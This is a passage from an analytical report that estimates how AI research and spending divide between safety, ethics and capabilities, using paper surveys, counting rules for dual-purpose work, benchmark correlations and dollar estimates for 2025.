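The ethics count includes papers on topics other than bias, so using it to measure work on bias gives too high a figure. There were 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 2,182 on safety. Safety therefore makes up 55% of the two combined, compared with 34% when all ethics papers are included. The mix of ethics topics also varies by conference. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy.

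The safety count has a similar problem. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with keeping control of AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, although these are the dangers that labs emphasise in their safety frameworks. That understates the useful research, since interpretability and alignment training could help with the same dangers. But most of the recent growth came from work on attacking models, defending them and restricting what they do, which rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%.

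Some of this growth is probably work on near-term harms that is labelled as safety research. A paper on stopping a chatbot from writing abuse could count as red-teaming or alignment training. When Roytburg and Miller told a language model how to recognise safety papers, their example was a method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content. Their keyword lists put "hate speech" and "content moderation" under ethics but "safety filters" under safety. Two papers about the same toxicity filter could therefore be counted in different fields because they use different words.

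Silva and Oduro designed their survey to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. This is partly because the survey's definitions class most papers on social bias as ethics, so the survey also recorded how each abstract describes the harm, whatever the paper's class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 describe racial harm in safety terms. More than half appeared at the three ethics conferences, so research on racial harm depends heavily on a few conferences where safety researchers seldom publish.

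### Why one survey finds 34% and another 49%

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including workshop papers. They kept any paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers, this step kept 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but it also kept many unrelated ones. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to remove papers whose main topic was neither field.

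A paper's final label then depended on its keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords as ethics, and one with both as mixed. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that described its testing could count as mixed. Safety papers make up 49% of the 5,833 that were not mixed.

The filtering also seems to have been uneven. Gemini kept 98% of the keyword matches from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but only 53% of those from NeurIPS, which publishes similar work.

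Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets and compared the labels. They used the categories Gemini assigned, which give slightly different results than the keywords do. The percentages in the table are calculated from their comparison and the two surveys' totals.

| Papers and labels | Safety as a share of safety plus ethics |
|---|---|
| All of Roytburg and Miller's papers except the mixed ones, by keyword | 49% |
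| Shared papers, by Gemini's labels | 52% |
| Shared papers, by Silva and Oduro's first-stage labels | 26% |
| The same, with reliability and explainability added to safety | 44% |
| All papers that Silva and Oduro kept in the first stage | 38% |
| All papers that they confirmed in the second stage | 34% |

Safety's share of the same papers falls from 52% under Roytburg and Miller's definition to 26% under Silva and Oduro's. Roytburg and Miller count explainability and robustness (whether a model still works when its inputs change) as safety, while Silva and Oduro put most of this work in a separate class. Moving that class into safety raises the share to 44%, so it accounts for about 18 points of the 26-point drop. Most of the rest comes from about 670 papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety or explainability and Silva and Oduro count as general machine learning. Some of these papers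 use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning.

The two surveys' results would probably have been even further apart if they had covered the same papers. By Silva and Oduro's first-stage labels, safety makes up 26% of the papers that appear in both surveys but 38% of all the papers they kept. One likely reason is that Roytburg and Miller's data leave out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, the year safety's share was highest. Those two conferences supplied 43% of Silva and Oduro's papers for that year.

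Silva and Oduro's figure is the better measure of safety research in the narrow sense, because their definition centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller's covers a wider field that includes making ordinary models reliable. Both figures are averages over several years of fast growth, so they understate safety's current share. By Silva and Oduro's definition, safety rose from 10% of the combined papers in 2020 to 51% in 2025.

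Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers separately, so the similar totals don't measure the balance between the two fields. The ethics set contains every paper from two conferences, while most of the safety papers come from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

### Do the two fields share researchers?

Staff counts and grant lists usually put each person or organisation in one field. Co-authorship records give a rough idea of how realistic that is. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship links between 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their data. They found that 83% of links connected authors in the same field, compared with about half if people had chosen co-authors at random.

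This probably overstates the divide. About 51% of these authors had written on both safety and ethics, or had written mixed papers. The published rates are 73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors and 83.1% overall, which is exactly consistent with a calculation that includes only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side, and either choice would make the fields look more separate.

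Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86% with the field labels shuffled at random, so most of this concentration would exist even without a divide between the fields.

The measured distance between the two fields is also less striking than it first appears. Within five co-authorship steps, 17% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 24% of pairs within safety and 15% of pairs within ethics. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly less likely to be within five steps of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher. The fields have different circles of co-authors, but a survey that assigned each researcher to just one field would misdescribe many who publish regularly.

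### What companies choose to publish

Strauss and colleagues looked at whether companies and universities study different things. Their data run from January 2020 to March 2025 and cover Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", a much wider category than safety research because it includes bias, privacy and the effects of products in use. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

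By this measure, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Their attention to bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now work on it. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

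Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a focus on existential risk. Both explanations are plausible, but publication data can't show that companies spend less on bias than they used to, because a company that finds bias in its own product has a legal reason to keep the result private. Companies may also be publishing less in general. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to keep ideas from competitors.

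Some bias work may also be counted under other categories, because each paper could have only one label. A test for racial bias, for example, might count as "testing and evaluation". The alignment category included work on making models functional and helpful, which improves the product as well as its safety.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the labs' priorities from their own websites, using 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. A language model classified each item as safety work or not, based on its title. The share of safety work rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

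The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that the analysis covered the company's main research page but missed its separate alignment blog, and gave 15 examples of posts that appeared only there. If half of the 86 posts in the analysis were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share to 57%. The reader used an AI model to compile the list and said there were many more.

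Another reader objected more broadly that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. A lab that gives safety 6% of its research compute, as Anthropic did for one week in July 2026, could still fill half of its research page with safety posts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also acknowledges that a blog post and an entry in an index of papers are not comparable units, which makes its comparison between labs especially weak.

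### The 2% figure

In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research, which ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* called "a drop in the bucket". According to Semafor, which reported the estimate, ETO deliberately used a broad definition of safety that covered bias as well as existential risk. The figure therefore cannot show how research divides between safety and ethics, and safety in the narrow sense would have had an even smaller share.

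A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the estimate, counting about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312% over that period, but safety's share of AI research was still about 2% because the rest of the field grew too.

If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO's database holds about 2.25 million articles on AI. That is more than 30 times as many as Silva and Oduro surveyed, and the database covers far more than the leading conferences. Safety and ethics together make up 9.2% of the papers at the ten conferences Silva and Oduro surveyed, so these subjects are probably much more common there than in AI research as a whole.

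ETO's latest data cover 2019 to 2024 but do not include safety's share of all AI research, so they cannot update the 2% figure. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 overall. Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772, and their annual output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American organisations. The database includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it undercounts Chinese research.

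## How should work that serves more than one purpose be counted?

Much of labs' safety spending goes to dual-purpose work, which makes a system safer and also more capable or easier to sell. How much of this work counts as safety spending depends on the counting rule. A lab with a $1 billion budget could report that 4% or 14% of it goes to safety without changing its projects, or 39% if it counted everything with some safety benefit.

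### Human feedback, interpretability and safeguards

To train a chatbot on human feedback, a company shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It uses many of these choices to train a second model that predicts what people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. People may pick an answer because it is correct, because it is polite or because it does exactly what the prompt asked, but the data record only which answer they chose. The training therefore makes the chatbot more useful, less toxic and more obedient together, and nobody can tell from the data how much of the cost went to each.

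Researchers disagree about whether training models on human preferences is alignment work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives arguments on both sides. The argument for counting it is that a very capable system could still misread what people want, so training models to follow human intentions seems worthwhile. The argument against is that people prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model to please them is largely training it to be smarter. The preferences are also often commercial, such as which of two pieces of code works better.

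Some people think research on human feedback even sped up AI development. In *how to talk about reasons why agi might not be near*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one person guessed that this research removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so drew a great deal of investment into AI. Another disagreed. The guess is hard to test because nobody knows how soon companies would have developed the method without alignment researchers.

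Interpretability tools have several uses, even though the field looks more like pure safety research. Suppose a team finds the pattern a language model uses to represent a person's ethnicity. A bias tester could check whether the pattern changes the model's advice about loans. Someone else could use the same method to look for signs of deception, and an engineer could use it to learn why the model fails at arithmetic. The lab pays to develop the method once, often before anyone knows which use will matter most.

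*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide aimed mainly at capabilities researchers, recommends looking for projects with this kind of overlap. It disputes the common view that safety work has to conflict with progress on capabilities or carry an "alignment tax" (a loss of performance).

Safeguards benefit the company as well as the public. Blocking harassment and dangerous requests helps protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. Safeguards can also bring in revenue if customers would not trust a powerful model without them.

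### Three rules and one budget

The simplest rule assigns a project's whole cost to its main purpose. A second counts only the extra cost, beyond what the lab would have spent if it had no concern about harm. A third divides the cost proportionally between purposes, for example by the hours staff spent on each.

Suppose a lab with a $1 billion budget spends $600 million on work that only improves capabilities, $250 million on human feedback, $60 million on safeguards, $40 million on interpretability, $40 million on research into deception and $10 million on bias tests. The table shows how much of each item counts as safety research and how much as near-term harm work. All the figures are invented.

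| Item (total, $ million) | Main purpose: safety / near-term | Extra cost: safety / near-term | Proportional: safety / near-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities only (600) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Human feedback (250) | 0 / 0 | 5 / 15 | 50 / 50 |
| Safeguards (60) | 0 / 60 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 30 |
| Interpretability (40) | 40 / 0 | 15 / 5 | 20 / 10 |
| Deception research (40) | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
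| Bias tests (10) | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Total | 80 / 70 | 65 / 45 | 125 / 100 |
| Share of budget | 8% / 7% | 6.5% / 4.5% | 12.5% / 10% |

The safety share is nearly twice as large under proportional division as under the extra-cost rule, mostly because of human feedback. The lab would have spent $230 million of the $250 million for human feedback anyway to make its chatbot useful, so only $20 million counts as safety under the extra-cost rule. But if 20% of the training was about obedience and refusing dangerous requests, $50 million counts as safety under proportional division.

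The split between safety and bias work changes much less than the totals do. Safety makes up 53% of the combined total when work is counted by main purpose, 59% by extra cost and 56% by proportional division. A comparison between the two fields might therefore hold under a different counting rule.

However, that stability depends on the table's assumption that safeguards are mainly meant to stop everyday abuse. If the lab decides instead that they are mainly meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, the main-purpose rule moves all $60 million to safety, which rises to $140 million, or 14% of the budget and 93% of the combined total. Under this rule, a small change of emphasis can move a whole project from one column to the other.

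The extra-cost rule has a different weakness, because someone has to decide what the lab would have done anyway. The table assumes that the lab would have run no bias tests without concern about harm. If the law requires those tests and the lab would have obeyed the law anyway, their extra cost is zero and near-term harm work falls from $45 million to $35 million. The same reasoning would exclude most fair-lending work at American banks, since the people who do it say it exists because of legal risk.

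Proportional division requires choosing a unit, and the choice can change the result substantially. Suppose 20% of the human-feedback examples concern obedience and dangerous requests, but they are short and use only 5% of the compute. Splitting the cost by compute rather than by number of examples would assign $12.5 million to safety instead of $50 million, and the lab's safety share would fall from 12.5% to about 9%.

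The extra-cost rule is best for finding out what a company gives up for safety, while proportional division is better for estimating how much effort goes into it. A lab could also leave the $350 million of dual-purpose work undivided and report it on its own line. Readers would then know that safety gets between $40 million and $390 million, and they could see from that range how much the headline figure depends on the rule.

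### Cleaner furnaces

Government statisticians faced this problem decades ago, when they began asking factories what they spent on pollution control. A filter on a chimney does nothing for production, so its whole cost counts. A new furnace that burns more cleanly also makes steel, so counting its full price would greatly overstate spending on pollution control.

The US Census Bureau, which began a regular survey of manufacturers' pollution-control costs in the 1970s, asked companies to report only the part of an investment that was due to pollution control. European statistics similarly count only the extra cost over a cheaper, dirtier alternative. If a clean furnace costs $10 million and an ordinary one $8 million, the company reports $2 million.

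The European system first applies a main-purpose test, which excludes spending that helps the environment but mainly serves a company's technical needs or the safety of its own workers. The same test for AI would exclude spending on a safeguard that a lab bought mainly to stop customers from sharing accounts, even if it sometimes caught a dangerous user.

Factory managers often had to guess what they would have bought if pollution had not mattered. This gets harder as clean equipment becomes standard, and once every furnace on the market is clean, they have no dirtier one to compare it with. The measured extra cost can then drop to zero even though the air stays clean. Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests raises the same problem. Every major company now does it, and few customers would want a chatbot without it, so an honest accountant might record little or no extra cost for one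 of the most widely used safety methods.

A steelmaker can get quotes for two furnaces, but an AI lab can't get a quote for the model it would have trained without any concern about harm. The lab could train a small model with and without the safety steps and scale up the difference in cost, although that difference may not grow in proportion to the model's size.

### When any help to capabilities counts as capabilities

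Two proposals from November 2026, one by Dean and Larsen and the other by Westover and Sheffield, class most dual-purpose work as capabilities work. Both are meant to slow AI development by limiting the compute that labs use to make models more capable, so they need a definition that labs can't easily get around.

Dean and Larsen count compute toward capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Under their scheme, a lab would log each computing job with details such as who ran it, on which chips and with what code or data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs.

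They apply the same principle to customers' conversations. In their illustrative disclosure, the lab later trains on some of these conversations. Those conversations use 2% of all compute and count towards capabilities. Adding this to the 64% for capabilities research brings the capabilities total to 66%.

Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities work exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they reject it because labs need room for safety research and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI, and they care little about how the definition treats jobs that use hardly any compute.

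This approach makes sense for slowing AI development, but it measures safety effort poorly. In the $1 billion lab, human feedback would count as capabilities, and so would interpretability if it helped engineers fix the model. Only deception research and bias tests, $50 million in total, would remain as other research. Safety research would be $40 million of that, or 4% of the budget, and safeguards would be listed separately. A theorist who uses little compute would barely count.

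Anthropic used a milder rule for its July figure of 6%, counting evenly mixed work as capabilities. A project that was mostly about safety but slightly improved the model would presumably count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capabilities under Dean and Larsen's. A lab could therefore publish a lower safety figure for the same work if it switched to their format.

In Dean and Larsen's example, other research gets 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of research compute, and adding safeguards brings the total to 8% of all compute. None of these numbers should be called the safety share, because "other research" can include product development unrelated to safety. They are easy to misread because Dean and Larsen loosely call this category "safety research" in their summary.

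The true figure could be higher or lower. Suppose a quarter of the other research is product development, which leaves 3% of all compute for safety, and 6 points of the 64% went to projects that were mainly for safety but made the model slightly more capable. If each project is counted by its main purpose, safety would get 9 of the 68 points of research compute, or 13%. If there were no such projects and half of the other research was product development, safety's share would be 2.9%.

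The choice of denominator matters here too. Dean and Larsen also show the same lab after a shift away from capabilities, with 19% of its compute going to capabilities research and 11% to other research. Other research nearly triples as a share of all compute but rises sixfold as a share of research compute, from 5.9% to 37% (11 ÷ 30). Most of the sixfold increase comes from cutting capabilities research.

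A company that faces a limit on capabilities compute has a motive to label capabilities work as something else, so both proposals treat misreporting as a risk. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to game the rules. But a small error in a large category can still greatly distort a small one. If a lab wrongly moved 6% of its capabilities research into other research, the capabilities figure would fall only from 64% to 60%, but other research would almost double, from 4% to 7.8%.

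A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had suggested in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that labs might separately report compute for AI research and development, for safety research and for outside users. A safety category would show spending on safety more directly. But an auditor would then have to decide what counts as safety, whereas Dean and Larsen's auditor only has to decide whether a job helps capabilities.

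Overlap can also change economists' advice about safety budgets. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. For the fixed shares that Gan tested, committing before knowing how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capability. A regulator who wanted to fix a safety share in advance would therefore need to know how much of the work was dual-purpose.

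### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Safetywashing means presenting capabilities or product work as safety work, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it happens: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. The first can distort counts of papers and staff, and the last can distort grant totals.

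Ren and colleagues examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to show progress on safety. They took 26 chatbot models and combined each model's results on 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for 71% of it. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test.

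A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that they are reversed. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results, scored so that higher always means safer.

| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
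| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotypes | 29% |
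| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| Weapons test, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. The two tests of human preference are in this group, which supports the view that much of the money spent on human feedback buys capability.

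Most bias tests are not strongly correlated with capability, but one of the two versions of BBQ, a test of social bias, is. In the first version, the question doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that names someone may be relying on a stereotype. In the second, the text supplies the answer, so the test mainly measures reading comprehension, and it has a 77% correlation with capability. The second version was meant only as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure.

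The choice of formula can have the same effect. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model gives each of its answers a 60% probability of being right and is right 60% of the time, while another gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both models' confidence is fully justified, but the first scores 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) and the second 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), only because the second is right more often. In the experiments, Brier scores had a 96% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, compared with 20% for a measure that removed the effect of accuracy.

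Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should focus on problems that will remain as models improve. This resembles the extra-cost rule, applied to results instead of spending. If the next model would be more truthful anyway, a project that makes the current one more truthful adds little. The argument is weaker for urgent problems, because people use the current model in the meantime. It also depends on past trends continuing in models far more capable than those tested.

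The exact correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, the 33% correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to more than 60%, so that test might be more closely tied to capability than it looks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might rank differently. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

Ren and colleagues counted benchmarks, which can cost very different amounts to work on, so their results don't show that half of safety spending is really capabilities spending. They also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency research, which covers much of interpretability. Interpretability alone accounted for 35% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's survey.

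A high correlation across models also doesn't prove that a particular project was safetywashing. A researcher might make a model more honest by changing only how it handles uncertainty, without making it more capable. Comparing the same model before and after the change would reveal this, even on a benchmark where scores generally rise with capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons. Researchers studying how well image classifiers cope with damaged pictures had proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later studies gradually returned to measures that did not.

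## What does an overall estimate of the split look like?

In 2025, alignment research probably received between $0.65 billion and $3.4 billion, and content moderation between $4.5 billion and $20 billion. The alignment estimate is about 1–7% of what five leading frontier labs spent on research, or less than 1% of what the biggest technology companies spent on data centres and equipment. The ranges are wide because several of the numbers behind them are guesses.

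### What to divide by

People use at least three totals for "AI spending". One is corporate AI investment, which Stanford HAI puts at $581.7 billion in 2025, up from $253.0 billion in 2024. This total includes funding rounds, share offerings, minority stakes and takeovers. Takeovers came to about $214 billion, and they mostly change who owns a company without paying for any research.

The second is capital spending, the money companies put into buildings, chips and other equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a similar figure of nearly $750 billion.

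Two calculations put spending in 2025 at roughly $420 billion. finanzen.at's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Bet* (2026) cites a forecast of almost $780 billion for those four companies and Oracle in 2026, up 87%, which implies $417 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent $250 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at about 70%, which would make the total $425 billion.

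Stanford HAI reports that Google alone spent more than $150 billion in 2025, which is inconsistent with Business Standard's figures. According to Business Standard, Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double its spending in the same quarter of 2025. Its spending in that 2025 quarter was therefore less than $26 billion.

Capital spending covers much more than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies used much of the rest to serve cloud customers or to select posts and advertisements for social networks. Capital spending also pays for data centres that last for years, whereas a research budget covers a single year.

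The best way to measure what labs give up for safety is to compare their safety spending with their total research spending. Zitron (2026) reports from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025 (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). In 2025 it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and $6.05 billion for serving customers, so research made up 64% of those payments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead puts the split of OpenAI's compute between these two uses at roughly even.

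Anthropic's split is similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, compared with at least 52% a year earlier.

A rough estimate of Anthropic's research budget for 2025 is $6 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year. If 60% of that went to research, it comes to $4.4 billion. The other $1.6 billion is a guess at researchers' pay, because Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other spending. Adding OpenAI's research budget brings the total to about $25 billion.

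The other three labs are Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 they together had computing capacity equivalent to 3.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's research budget was about $11,000 for each H100-equivalent it used, and Anthropic's was about $5,000. The three labs would have spent $16 billion at Anthropic's rate or $35 billion at OpenAI's. This puts the total for all five labs at perhaps $40–60 billion, and the calculations below use $50 billion.

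| Denominator | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment | $582 billion (measured) | No full-year figure yet |
| Big technology companies' capital spending | $420 billion (inferred) | $720–740 billion (companies' plans) |
| Five labs' research and development | $40–60 billion (inferred) | Around $100 billion (guessed) |

The guess for 2026 assumes that research budgets doubled, but they may have grown faster. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, triple its 2025 bill. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, 2.6 times its total for all of 2025. But some of that paid for expensive short-term capacity, which Anthropic buys when customer demand exceeds its supply.

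Adding the three denominators together would count some money three times. When investors buy shares in OpenAI, their money counts as corporate investment. It counts again as research spending when OpenAI pays Microsoft to train a model, and as capital spending when Microsoft uses the payment to buy chips.

### Low and high values for 2025

| Work | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research inside labs | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | Inferred |
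| Alignment research outside labs | $0.15 billion | $0.4 billion | Inferred |
| Safeguards | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | Guessed |
| Content moderation | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Low inferred, high guessed |
| Bias work | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | Guessed |

The high value for alignment inside labs is 6% of all five labs' 2025 research budgets, based on Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026. It is probably too high, because the 6% includes evaluations for misuse and the other labs may do less. The low value is 1%, which assumes that a third of Anthropic's safety compute went to alignment and that the average lab gave alignment half the share Anthropic did. As a check, the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted would cost $373 million at $1 million each for pay and compute, a little below the low value.

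Both percentages treat a share of compute as if it were a share of money, which may understate what labs spend on alignment.

For work outside the labs, the two values are about a quarter and 70% of the $566 million in grants that Manifund lists for 2025. The rest went to training, campaigns, policy and other work.

Nobody publishes the cost of safeguards. The five labs' total spending on compute, including compute that serves customers, also comes to about $50 billion when scaled up from figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The high estimate for safeguards is 4% of that, the share at Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab, and the low estimate is a tenth of the high one. OpenAI introduced its costly new monitoring only in August 2026, so the figure for 2026 should be higher.

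The low value for moderation is the sum of TikTok's $2 billion and the $2.5 billion that Facebook reported in 2021, both per year. It leaves out every other platform, but both companies' totals include some work other than moderation. The high value is the sum of TikTok's $2 billion, the $12 billion a year that Meta's later statements imply, and a guess of $6 billion for all other platforms.

For bias work, the low value is what 100 large lenders would pay if each employed ten analysts at $200,000 apiece. The high value assumes that 1,000 large companies each spend $10 million on responsible AI and that a fifth of that money goes to fairness. Neither value includes the profit a lender gives up by choosing a fairer model.

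### The shares

In the next table, "inferred" means that the result comes mainly from published figures and a stated assumption. "Guessed" means that the result depends heavily on a number with no published basis.

| Definition | Total | Compared with five labs' research ($50 billion) | Compared with capital spending ($420 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: alignment only | $0.65–3.4 billion | 1.3–6.8% (inferred) | 0.15–0.8% (inferred) |
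| Middle: plus safeguards | $0.85–5.4 billion | 1.7–10.8% (guessed) | 0.2–1.3% (guessed) |
| Wide: plus moderation and bias work | $5.55–27.4 billion | 11% (inferred) to 55% (guessed) | 1.3% (inferred) to 6.5% (guessed) |

None of the cells is measured, because no lab publishes its alignment spending.

The 55% only compares two amounts of spending. It does not mean that labs spend half their research money on preventing harm, because social networks and banks pay for most of the work in the wide definition, from other budgets.

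Switching denominators changes every percentage by a factor of more than eight, a larger effect than changing any single input in the first column of totals. With the denominator fixed, the most important input depends on the definition. For alignment alone, it is the share of research money that labs spend on alignment. Raising that share from 1% to 6% adds $2.5 billion, while raising outside funding from its low to its high value adds only $0.25 billion, so better grant records would do little to narrow the range.

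Under the wide definition, moderation accounts for $15.5 billion (71%) of the $21.9 billion gap between the low and high totals. A breakdown of Meta's "safety and security" spending would probably improve the wide estimate more than any other single disclosure.

Uncertainty about the labs' total research budget has little effect on the narrow percentages, because most of the alignment figure is calculated as a percentage of that budget. As the budget rises from $40 billion to $60 billion, the narrow range stays at about 1–7%, while the top of the wide range falls from 67% to 47%.

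The counting rule for dual-purpose work could also change the results. In the imaginary $1 billion lab, dividing such work proportionally gave a safety share about one and a half times as large as counting it by main purpose. The same proportional increase here would raise the high value for alignment inside labs from $3 billion to $4.7 billion.

### Does moderation outweigh alignment?

If platforms' budgets count, moderation almost certainly received more money than alignment in 2025. The low estimate for moderation, $4.5 billion, exceeds the high estimate for alignment, $3.4 billion. Alignment could have received more only if its spending was near the top of its range, other platforms spent almost nothing, and at least a quarter of the money from Meta and TikTok went to something other than moderation. With platforms' budgets included, alignment's share of the money for all four kinds of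 work would be between 3% and 41%.

Without the platforms, the only moderation left is toxicity filtering in the labs' own products, which is part of the safeguards figure. If half of the safeguards money pays for this filtering, the filtering receives $0.1–1 billion. Alignment then probably receives more, though the ranges overlap. Alignment's share of the total for alignment, safeguards and bias work would be between 14% and 89%.

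The estimate could also count only moderation of harmful AI-generated content, such as fake nude images. If that were 5% of platforms' moderation spending, it would be between $0.2 billion and $1 billion, again probably less than alignment spending. The claim that companies spend more on policing speech than on controlling AI therefore depends on counting the removal of posts that people wrote.

The comparison is less certain for 2026. Six per cent of a $100 billion research budget would be $6 billion, more than the low estimate for moderation. Moderation budgets may also be shrinking as Meta replaces contractors with language models.

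### From 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1

People who want more money for safety often compare safety spending with capabilities spending. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an online appeal, puts capabilities spending at 1,000 times alignment spending but shows no calculation, and the figure's origin is unclear. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range from 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1 and notes that the ratio depends on the counting method. A machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

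The 10,000-to-1 figure is too high if safety funding is $150–400 million a year, as the same summary estimates. Capabilities spending would then have to be $1.5–4 trillion, far more than any of the totals for 2025. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to be only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Dividing the $582 billion of corporate investment by $150–400 million gives a ratio between 1,450 and 3,900 to 1.

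The table shows what different choices produce.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 2014: corporate AI investment to research on existential risk ($19.0 billion to $1.75 million) | 10,900 to 1 |
| 2024: corporate AI investment to main funders' grants ($253 billion to $111 million) | 2,300 to 1 |
| 2025: corporate AI investment to grants ($582 billion to $566 million) | 1,030 to 1 |
| 2025: capital spending to grants ($420 billion to $566 million) | 740 to 1 |
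| 2025: five labs' research to grants ($50 billion to $566 million) | 88 to 1 |
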